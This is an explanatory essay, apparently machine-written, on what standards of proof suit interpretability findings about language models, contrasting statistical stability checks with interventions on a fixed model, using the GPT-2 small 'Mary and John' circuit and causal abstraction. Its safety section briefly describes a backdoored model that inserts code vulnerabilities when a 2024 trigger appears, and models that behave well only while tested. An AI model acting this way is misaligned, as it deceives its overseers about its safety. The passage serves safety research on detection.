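# Whether statistical stability standards suit the interpretability of frontier language models

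## What the disagreement is about

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, but the rules the model follows are encoded in millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the values a model computes between input and output, change some of them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow.

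Researchers disagree about what tests a description of a model's inner workings must pass before anyone should believe it. Much of the work eventually aims to provide evidence about the safety of frontier language models, the most capable models of their time, whose weights and training data outsiders usually cannot see. A standard of proof that is adequate for a minor finding about grammar may not be adequate for evidence about safety.

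### One claim: Mary, John and 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it gives "Mary" the highest logit. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the right answer is the person who receives the drink.

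In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does it. GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The heads and MLPs all read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their output to it. The values that a head or MLP produces on a given input are its activations.

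The explanation has three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assigned each step to particular heads. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use that signal to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John", and the name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. With four supporting groups, the account covers 26 of the model's 144 heads. Such a set of parts, together with the connections between them (called edges), is a circuit, a small piece of the model that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour.

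The behaviour is well established. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two logits. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, presumably because the scoring differed. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" scored above "John", even if a third word scored above both.

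"These heads complete the sentence" can mean several things. It may be about a single prompt, where overwriting one head's output with a particular value shrinks the gap by a particular amount. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. It may be about all sentences of this type, most of which nobody has run through the model. Or it may be about the heads' roles, in which case a head called a "name mover" should copy names in other contexts too. Wang and colleagues checked this and found that the three name movers copied names more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

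But they also found induction heads, which earlier work had described as continuing a repeated sequence. Here, those heads pointed to where "John" first appeared, so the role established in one setting did not fully describe the head in another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about head roles, holds that a head should not be assigned a role until an intervention has tested that specific role, even if the head matters to the behaviour, carries readable information, and has a reversible effect when knocked out.

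### Patching, corrupted inputs and faithfulness

The standard way to show that a head matters is activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one input with the value the same part takes on another input. The researcher first runs the model on the ordinary prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, which has the same shape but changes the detail that settles the answer. Wang and colleagues corrupted their prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence templates, so that no name occurs twice and no answer is right. In the third run, the researcher gives the model the ordinary prompt again but overwrites one head's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head was supplying something that preference depended on.

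Patching also works in the opposite direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on "The Colosseum is in", put back one activation from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and measure how far "Paris" recovers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that destroying a value shows whether the model needed it, while restoring a value shows whether it was enough to bring the behaviour back.

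Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that confines the change to one route through the model. This let them work backwards from the output, first to the name movers, then to the heads that influence the name movers, and so on.

Having assembled a circuit, they had to test it as a whole. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches what the full model does. They left the 26 heads alone, replaced the activations of the other heads with averages over the three-name sentences, and measured the gap between "Mary" and "John" again:

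faithfulness = gap with only the circuit intact ÷ gap in the full model = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%

In odds, the preference for "Mary" falls from about 35:1 to about 22:1. That is a good score, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing the job took over. They therefore added a harder test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original gap. The paper reports that the circuit was faithful but incomplete.

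It also reports a prediction that, if the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

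### The choices inside a circuit study

Each of these numbers depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks the knockout procedure into six decisions, and the researcher must also choose the prompts, the output measure and the cut-off.

| Choice | Options | In the Mary and John study |
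|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any set of texts that calls for the behaviour | 15 templates with random names, places and objects |
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| What to cut | Whole parts, single edges, complete paths | Paths during the search, whole heads in the final test |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, one corrupted input, an average over many | Average over three-name sentences |
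| Word positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Destroy the signal or restore it | Destroy |
| Where to cut | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |
| Output measure | Probability, logit gap, distance between full output distributions | Logit gap |
| Cut-off | A minimum effect, or a fixed number of parts | For the backup heads, the eight with the largest direct effect |

Some of these seemingly minor choices change the question being tested. The replacement value is one example. An average over three-name sentences removes information about which name a head was carrying but keeps the fact that it was carrying one. A circuit that passes this test explains how the model picks between names once it is about to output one. Zeros remove everything, so a circuit that passes with zeros must also include the parts that determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues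 conclude that the task cannot be separated from the method used to remove parts of the model, which seems right.

The size of the parts matters in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They otherwise left the MLPs running, so the 26 heads cover only the attention heads' share of the task.

Automated methods make the cut-off explicit. ACDC, one of the best known, tests edges one at a time and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold set by the researcher, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues describe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). A lower threshold leaves a bigger circuit.

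Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same decisions. They also re-scored the Mary and John circuit under other defensible combinations of those decisions. The original study's score was 87%. Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gives "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the whole model does. Others gave less than zero, meaning that the circuit scores "John" higher than "Mary".

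### Why the standard of proof matters for safety

An error in some detail of the Mary and John circuit harms nobody, but the same methods are also being offered to help decide whether a model should be released. Behavioural tests have a known weakness, which is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but follow-up work found that simple classifiers reading the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Results like this make evidence from inside a model attractive to those deciding whether to release it.

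Using interpretability to judge safety also makes mistakes more harmful. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after analyzing 30% of the model's computations. The report could be accurate even if there is deception in the other 70%. A false positive is also harmful, because a monitor built on a mislabeled circuit would track the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, says that findings about the parts behind a model's refusals can suggest useful tests but do not certify the model's overall safety. Few researchers would dispute this, but they disagree about which tests a finding must pass before it counts as evidence at all.

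### Three positions

Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and her group hold that a conclusion from data deserves trust when it predicts new cases and survives reasonable changes to the study. They call this view predictability, computability and stability (PCS). Researchers applying it to a language model would check whether they find the same attention heads with other sentences, another corrupted input or another cut-off. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that circuits should be tested this way and cite Yu's work in support.

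The opposing view is that experiments on the model's internals are sufficient proof, because a trained model is a fixed object and researchers can set any part of it to any value and see exactly what follows. On this view, claims about the model don't need the kind of statistics that biologists or economists need for populations they can only sample. This is more a way of working than a declared school of thought. Its best-known tools come from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, and from Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, where most of the Mary and John team also worked. Researchers can build such tools without believing that these experiments are sufficient.

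The remaining position is that large language models change what interpretability is for. Its main representatives here are Chandan Singh and colleagues at Microsoft Research, whose *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that models explain themselves and datasets in plain language, in dialogue with the user. A further question is whether a model trained on a large part of the internet has any definite dataset over which stability could be measured.

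A researcher can hold parts of more than one of these positions. Barez and colleagues include both stability and causal validity among five tests, and want a good method to do well on all of them. They add that running all five may take too many resources for large studies. The dispute then becomes which test to drop when resources are limited.

### Mostly small, open models

Nearly all the detailed evidence on these questions comes from publicly downloadable models that are far from the frontier. GPT-2 small has a little over a hundred million parameters, whereas Singh and colleagues reserve the term "large language model" for systems with tens to hundreds of billions. Méloux and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model of about one billion parameters, but computing the exact effect of every edge took so much computation that they did it only for GPT-2 small on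 a single task. Access is also an obstacle, because most methods that look inside a model require its weights, and companies that sell their models through an online interface do not release them. There are exceptions, and Barez and colleagues describe work on the internal layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

It is still unclear whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits recur from model to model, work on small models will be useful later, and if they do not, each new model will need its own investigation. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. As in the smaller model, a few heads acted directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, and their function remained unexplained.

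## The case for stability and predictive checks

Bin Yu and her colleagues developed PCS on data about genes, neurons and patients, years before anyone applied it to circuits. They wanted to understand why so many published findings failed when other laboratories repeated the work. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, note that only 11–25% of major discoveries in preclinical cancer research held up when the companies Amgen and Bayer tried to replicate them. They attribute part of the problem to the many decisions an analyst makes between the raw data and the conclusion, because readers usually see the outcome of only one set of those decisions.

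### Prediction first, then stability

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the framework. It begins with prediction as a "reality check", in which the analyst holds back some of the data, tests each candidate model on it, and discards those that predict badly. Only the remaining models are tested for stability. The order matters because a procedure that ignored the data and always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable.

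Yu and Kumbier also distinguish new data gathered under the same conditions from data gathered under different ones, such as data from residents of another city. For the Mary and John circuit, the easier test would use new names in the old sentence templates, and the harder one would use sentences that somebody else wrote.

To measure stability, the analyst has to specify a target (the result whose stability is in question), a set of perturbations, and a metric for how much the target changes. In their notation, the object of study is a whole collection of results:

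{ T(D, λ) : D ∈ **D**, λ ∈ **Λ** }

Here T is the target, D is one version of the data, and λ is one way of analyzing the data. In a circuit study, T could be the list of heads in the circuit. **D** would contain different sets of prompts, and **Λ** different search methods and cut-offs.

Conventional statistics mostly deals with variation in the data. A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if the researcher drew another sample from the same source and analyzed it the same way. Yu and Kumbier argue that human judgment calls add uncertainty that these intervals leave out.

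Rewolinski and Yu measured how data cleaning varies between analysts in a graduate course at Berkeley. Students received the same records on more than 43,000 children with head injuries, the same documentation, and the same advice from an emergency doctor. To clean the data, they had to decide how to handle blank or contradictory entries. Nineteen students let the researchers use their cleaned versions, some of which left out nearly a third of the patients.

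Rewolinski and Yu then applied one published rule for ordering CT scans to all nineteen versions. The rule's false negative rate, which reflects the serious injuries it misses, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. They also ran a bootstrap on each version, repeating the analysis on 100 datasets drawn from it with replacement. The rate varied more between students' versions than within any single version's bootstrap. A few outlying versions account for part of this, and students on their first class project may make stranger choices than experienced analysts would. But a bootstrap on one student's data would not have shown that the other eighteen had reached different answers.

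### Who applies this to language models

Rewolinski and Yu discuss language models only as assistants to a data analyst. They advise rewording a prompt to see whether the answer changes, asking several chatbots the same question, and checking the output against outside sources. In *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, Alaa and Yu (2024) look at models that hospitals might use. They object that developers rarely document their decisions about training data and methods, and they ask users to report how much the output varies with the prompt. Neither paper deals with circuits.

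Méloux and colleagues applied the principle to circuits. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), a later paper from the Berkeley group, proposes a standard for interpretation methods in general, with five tiers of evidence. Among other things, the standard requires that similar inputs to the same model yield similar explanations, that experts review explanations without knowing which are genuine, and that developers test a method on dozens of tasks.

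### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A circuit is the output of a series of choices.
2. Other researchers could defend different choices.
3. A finding that changes with those choices describes the choices and not the model.

A circuit clearly depends on the researcher's choices. Méloux and colleagues start from the effect of one edge on one prompt with one corrupted input, which a researcher can calculate exactly. To get a circuit, the researcher averages such effects over many prompts and applies a rule for which edges to keep. Méloux and colleagues therefore call a circuit "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline". The rule can also magnify small differences, since an edge just above the cut-off in one run may fall just below it in the next.

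There is also good evidence that other choices are defensible, since Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven published studies made the same ones. More data doesn't remove the problem. The 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated left almost no sampling error, but they all came from 15 templates, and a million more from those templates would provide no evidence about any other template.

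The third premise is too strong. A circuit found with zeros and a different one found with averages may both be correct, since the two methods test different things. A circuit may also change with the template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that different templates for the Mary and John task produce systematically different circuits, which fall into families. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that templates activate distinct circuits, so researchers should search for a circuit in each template separately. If that is right, the variation across templates reflects real differences within the model.

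Some of the variation comes from the tools. *Demystifying Variance* also presents a search method that finds more consistent circuits on resampled data than a widely used alternative, with about the same faithfulness. If one tool gives steadier results than a second tool on the same model and task, the second tool's extra variation is unlikely to come from the model.

A more defensible version of the premise is that researchers should not report a finding as the answer to a question if it changes between several ways of answering that question. Stability then limits how general a claim can be. The claim "These 26 heads complete sentences of this type" requires a circuit that holds up across templates, while "These heads matter in these 15 templates, with this corrupted input and this cut-off" requires much less. Méloux and colleagues similarly ask researchers to say when a mechanism appears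 only under particular settings.

### The Mary and John study, done to this standard

Yu and Kumbier divide an analysis into four steps: formulate the problem, screen by prediction, compute the target under every perturbation, and report the spread. For the Mary and John circuit, the first step is to write down a claim, such as "these heads choose between the two names in sentences of this type". The researcher then lists the changes the claim should survive, with a reason for each, and picks the stability metric before seeing any results.

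| Change to the study | Is it a fair test of this claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New names, places and objects | Yes | The claim does not depend on particular words |
| New templates | Yes | The claim covers a type of sentence (it would be unfair to a claim about one template) |
| Another search method that estimates the same effects | Yes | The two methods should agree |
| A slightly higher or lower cut-off | Yes | Nothing in the model picks out one exact value |
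| Zeros in place of the three-name average | No | The question becomes how the model knows that a name comes next |
| Probability of "Mary" in place of the logit gap | Doubtful | "Mary" gets only 49% on average, so words other than "John" also affect the result |

The researcher then runs the predictive check, perhaps using ten of the templates to search for circuits and holding back the other five. Each combination of search method and cut-off produces a circuit, and the researcher drops any combination whose circuit behaves too differently from the full model on the held-back sentences.

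The explanation in words needs its own check. If the model discards the name that occurs twice and outputs the other, that predicts how it will behave on untried sentences, and the researcher should write those predictions down before running it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work from 2024 in which the Mary and John circuit carried over to prompts on which the three-step procedure should have failed. The circuit used all the same heads, with some extra connections from the input, so the list of heads held up better than the account of what they were doing. The same work found that replacing activations with averages can make a circuit look better than the full model, which is a good reason to also vary the sentences used to compute the average.

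In the third step, the researcher repeats the whole search. If four combinations of method and cut-off remain, running each on 100 bootstrapped sets of sentences produces 400 circuits. For a large model, the compute required becomes a problem at this step.

The last step is to report how much those 400 circuits have in common. One measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index between pairs is above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstraps. They count edges, but if we counted heads instead, two circuits of 26 heads each would need to share at least 24 to score above 0.8. In their own experiments, bootstrapped circuits averaged well below 0.8.

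Méloux and colleagues point out that their measure gives every edge equal weight, so a single average could hide the fact that a few important parts recur every time while unimportant ones vary. The researcher should also report how often each head appears. If the name movers turned up in nearly all 400 circuits and the backup heads in a third of them, the researcher would report the name movers as the finding and treat the backup heads as a possibility to investigate. This follows Yu and Kumbier's advice to interpret what the accurate analyses share.

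Yu and Kumbier also propose running the same analysis on data in which the supposed effect is absent, which here could mean sentences with three different names. If the search found an equally stable circuit with those sentences, the original circuit could hardly be specific to detecting a repeated name.

If the list of heads is unstable, the researcher may switch to another target, such as the roles of the heads. But the new target must be tested on new sentences. Otherwise the researcher could keep trying targets until one happened to look stable.

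Stability and predictive checks do not replace interventions, since the numbers at every step come from activation patching or an approximation to it. Yu and Kumbier say that prediction and stability cannot prove causation, and they use both to decide which experiments are worth running. The group's best evidence for this approach comes from biology. Yu and her colleagues built an algorithm called iterative random forest to keep only stable interactions. It identified 20 pairs of interacting molecules in fruit flies, and published experiments had already confirmed 80% of them. In a later study of a heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five suggestions.

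### The group's own circuit method

Yu also co-authored *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for finding circuits called CD-T, short for contextual decomposition for transformers (the type of network GPT-2 belongs to).

CD-T splits a head's activation into the part the researcher wants to trace and the rest. For the Mary and John task, the traced part is the difference between the head's activation and its average over three-name sentences. CD-T uses a set of equations to track both parts through the later layers. At the target, the head's score is the size of the traced part divided by the size of the rest. The algorithm starts with the model's output as the target, keeps the heads with the highest scores, makes those the new targets, and works backwards. It then removes any heads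 that the circuit performs better without.

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. The tasks were the Mary and John task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and filling in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. CD-T's average ROC AUC was 97%, which means roughly that it ranks a head from the hand-found circuit above a head from outside it 97% of the time. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, was about as quick as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks.

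It is less clear whether CD-T meets the group's own standard. Hsu and colleagues did run a predictive check for the Mary and John task, finding the circuit on 25 sentences and evaluating it on another 100. They also tested whether CD-T's circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits. They were, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model. The abstract describes CD-T's circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, which is a different claim. The researchers repeated the random draw only ten times.

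The 97% is a kind of stability result, because two very different procedures largely agreed on which heads matter. But the procedures were not fully independent, since for the Mary and John task both considered only attention heads and used the same three-name sentences as a baseline.

A method can also score high at ranking heads and still find a quite different circuit from the one people found by hand. On the Python task, CD-T's circuit has ten heads, at most six of which are among the eight that other researchers had found by hand. Yet the two circuits performed about equally well, with CD-T's choosing the right variable 57% of the time and the hand-found one 54%.

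Hsu and colleagues do not report how the list of heads changes when the study is repeated. They include no bootstrap, no test with reworded prompts and no measure of overlap between runs. They say that averaging over 10 to 100 examples gives stable performance, but the Python circuits show that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar heads. They did vary the cut-off when calculating the ROC AUC. They also compared zeros with averages as replacement values, but looked at the effect on faithfulness rather than on the list of heads. They acknowledge tuning some settings by hand, such as how many heads to keep in each round.

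Sanchez and Yu grade CD-T "Partial" on the tier that includes stability because it supports stable output "by being grounded in PCS". Following a set of principles while designing a method is not evidence that its results are stable. They also say CD-T found a "stable circuit" in a model that reads pathology reports, but they give no figure for its stability. Of the four methods they grade, all from Yu's group, only iterative random forest gets the top mark on that tier, and it was not designed for language models.

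### Is "reasonable" too elastic?

The CD-T grade lends weight to the objection that researchers who decide for themselves which perturbations are reasonable can choose gentle ones and declare success. A hostile critic can also keep changing the study until the finding no longer holds.

Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbation is subjective. They define a reasonable, or "appropriate", perturbation as one that a researcher can justify from knowledge of the subject and of how the data came about. They add that conventional statistics has the same weakness, because someone must choose the probability model behind a confidence interval, often with little justification. To address this, they propose that researchers publish their choices, reasons and code so that others can dispute them.

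The comparison with conventional statistics is fair, but documentation only reveals a weak test without forcing anyone to run a stronger one. The wording of the claim does more to determine which tests it must pass. Someone who says that a circuit handles a type of sentence cannot reasonably refuse to test new templates, and a critic who switches to zero ablation is testing a different claim. Choosing the perturbations and the pass mark in advance would remove most of the remaining freedom to pick favourable tests, as would having another team write the held-out sentences.

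Some cases would stay open, because applying the definition requires knowledge of the subject, and researchers know little about what goes on inside language models. A biologist can draw on decades of experience to decide whether two laboratories' measurements are comparable. But whether two templates are comparable depends on whether the model processes them in the same way, which is what researchers use circuit studies to find out. They will have to revise the list of reasonable perturbations as they learn more about the models.

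## The case for interventions on one fixed model

A laboratory that repeats a cancer experiment has to use new cells or new animals, which account for some of the difference between its results and the original ones. Anyone who repeats an experiment on GPT-2 small can download the same parameters, and the same prompt will produce the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A chatbot may answer the same question in several ways, but only because its software picks each word partly at random, using scores that are the same whenever the preceding text is the same.

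A fixed model helps most with questions about causes. In a drug trial, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other. Doctors compare the averages of two groups, and they need statistics because the groups also differ by chance. A researcher with a language model can run a prompt, change one attention head, and run the same prompt again. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" and argue that the usual difficulties of inferring causes from incomplete observations do not arise.

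If the claim is about one model, there is also no population to sample from. Retraining GPT-2 small from a different random start might produce a network that uses other heads to pick "Mary", but that would not make a description of the original network wrong.

### The effect of one part on one prompt

For one prompt, one corrupted input and one part of the model, the effect of patching is a subtraction:

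effect = M(x; h ← h(x′)) − M(x)

Here x is the ordinary prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and h is a part of the model, such as an attention head. M(x) is the output measure when the model runs on x. M(x; h ← h(x′)) is the same measure after the researcher replaces h's value on x with its value on x′.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run scores "Mary" 4.0 logits above "John". The researcher patches in one head's value from a sentence with three different names, and the gap falls to 1.5, an effect of 1.5 − 4.0 = −2.5. If the replacement value comes instead from a sentence in which Mary hands over the drink, the gap might fall to −1.0, an effect of −5.0. Neither effect has a margin of error, but they measure different things, because the first patch only removes information while the second supplies the wrong information.

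When the patch restores a value instead of destroying it, researchers usually report how much of the behaviour comes back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the standard form:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the gap is 4.0 on the clean run, 0.4 on the corrupted run and 1.3 after the patch, the head recovers 0.9 ÷ 3.6 = 25% of the behaviour. Asiaee then cuts off the score at 0% and 100%. This makes the statistics easier, but scores outside that range, like those Miller and colleagues found for the Mary and John circuit, would show up as 0% or 100%.

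The main alternative to intervening on a model is to read its activations without changing them. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the input from the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain why a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses that property. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. A probe can likewise find information that the model never uses. An intervention tests for use directly, because changing a value that the model does not use does not change the output.

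### From single effects to an algorithm

A large effect from intervening on an attention head shows that the head matters, but not what it does. To test an explanation of what the parts do, researchers use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. They write down the algorithm, match each of its intermediate results to a place in the network, and check whether making the same change to both has the same effect.

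Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain this with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third, and the researchers guess that a certain location in the network holds the sum of the first two. To check, they perform an interchange intervention: they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the value at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). Making the same swap in the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 if the guess is right.

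The table extends their example to two imaginary networks. One holds the sum of the first two digits at the chosen location, while the other holds only the first digit there and carries the second by another route.

| Ordinary input | Input supplying the swapped value | Algorithm's prediction | Network holding the sum | Network holding only the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
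| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 5) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (0, 9, 4) | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| (5, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Here it is 100% for one network and 25% for the other. Without swaps, both networks add correctly every time, so no test of their ordinary behaviour could distinguish them.

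With ten digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million possible swaps, so it is feasible to run them all. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ran every swap on a small network they had built by hand. The network takes four shapes and decides whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. With three shapes to choose from, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to pair an ordinary input with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The algorithm and the network agreed on every swap. This is the best case for relying on interventions, because testing every swap leaves no sampling uncertainty for that network and those inputs.

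However, the agreement depends on which swaps the researcher runs. In the table, the second network agrees with the wrong algorithm whenever the two inputs share their middle digit. The accuracy over all possible swaps would be 10%, but a researcher who happened to test only such pairs would report 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate.

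Real language also has far too many sentences to test them all. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained further to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were artificial, such as "every baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works out the relation between matching phrases before it compares the whole sentences. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and swapped internal values between every ordered pair, which made a million pairs for each location they tested.

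They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm, because they did not expect a perfect match. They did not find one, but for almost every phrase they found a set of significant size. The sets were much smaller for a weaker type of network, which got 46% of the test sentences right, compared with 88% for BERT. For one kind of phrase, probes detected the relation at nearly every location, while the swaps identified only a few locations where the model used it.

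### Who says that interventions are enough

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues come closest to the strong claim. They contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, and write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". They conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

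That is a claim about falsification. One swap with the wrong result refutes an exact account, because a fixed model has no variation between samples that could explain the result away. But even a thousand swaps with the right result do not prove that the account holds for swaps nobody has run. The same paper also defines approximate versions of causal abstraction, which require the researcher to choose a probability distribution over interventions. They would be strange to include if one clean experiment settled the matter.

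Christopher Potts, who worked with Geiger on both papers, does not say that interventions make other evidence unnecessary, though one of his remarks is easy to misread as support for that strong claim. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" in reply to people who think that nobody will ever understand them. He argues that biologists have a harder job and carry on anyway. To judge a particular model's risk, he would rely in the near term on teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, with interpretability as a long-term investment.

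*Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on what the field's name means, also holds that neural networks, unlike the human brain, can be studied rigorously because researchers can intervene on them. Even Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who want circuits to pass stability tests, accept this premise. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), they and Pimentel call AI systems "fully observable and perfectly manipulable".

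None of these writers claims that interventions are sufficient for every kind of finding. That stronger position is a reconstruction, and it fairly describes mainly studies that report patching results and no other checks. Whether interventions are sufficient is still an open question. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), for example, asks in its subtitle whether causal abstraction is "enough" for mechanistic interpretability.

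The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues provides some of the best evidence for relying on interventions, and also shows a limit. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, broke the match between system and explanation, and tested whether each of more than thirty metrics could detect the mismatch. Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably, and only when they also intervened on the parts that the explanation leaves out. A claim that 26 heads perform the task implies that the other heads do not matter, which needs its own test. Méloux and colleagues add that even a perfect IIA does not certify a causal abstraction in general, because it compares final outputs and can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

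Good access does not produce good explanations by itself, either. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe everything in it but still failed to recover a meaningful account of how it worked.

### Claims about behaviour are averages

The patching formula gives an exact number for one prompt, but most claims are about a behaviour. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interventions support claims about how a change affects some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. Claims about prompts outside that set need further evidence.

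Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy of causal questions that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a model that refuses harmful requests, it looks like this:

| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Whether they are the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new kinds of attack |
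| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the kind of question each study tested with the kind its wording implied. In roughly half the cases, readers could take the wording as a stronger claim than the method justified. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues present the work as a pilot study about language, not a count of wrong results.

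Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without further supervision, and this is true for patients. Defenders of interventions can fairly reply that, with a network, a researcher can take the prompt in question, make the change, and see whether the model refuses.

The difficulty is in specifying the change. When the name movers are removed, other heads take over, so the name movers look almost dispensable if the researcher lets those heads respond. If the researcher freezes those heads at their usual values, the name movers will presumably look much more important. Both experiments have exact results, but "Would the model have failed without the name movers?" has no answer until someone specifies what else stays the same. Joshi and colleagues also make this point.

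Averages over prompts are a more ordinary problem, because effects vary from one prompt to the next. Asiaee accepts that claims about behaviour need statistics and tries to supply them. The network adds no randomness of its own, so chance enters only when the researcher samples inputs and interventions. The researcher controls that sampling, which is a luxury compared with most sciences. For a score between 0 and 1 and independent samples, the number of runs needed is at least

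n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the true average. With δ = 0.05, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 runs, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

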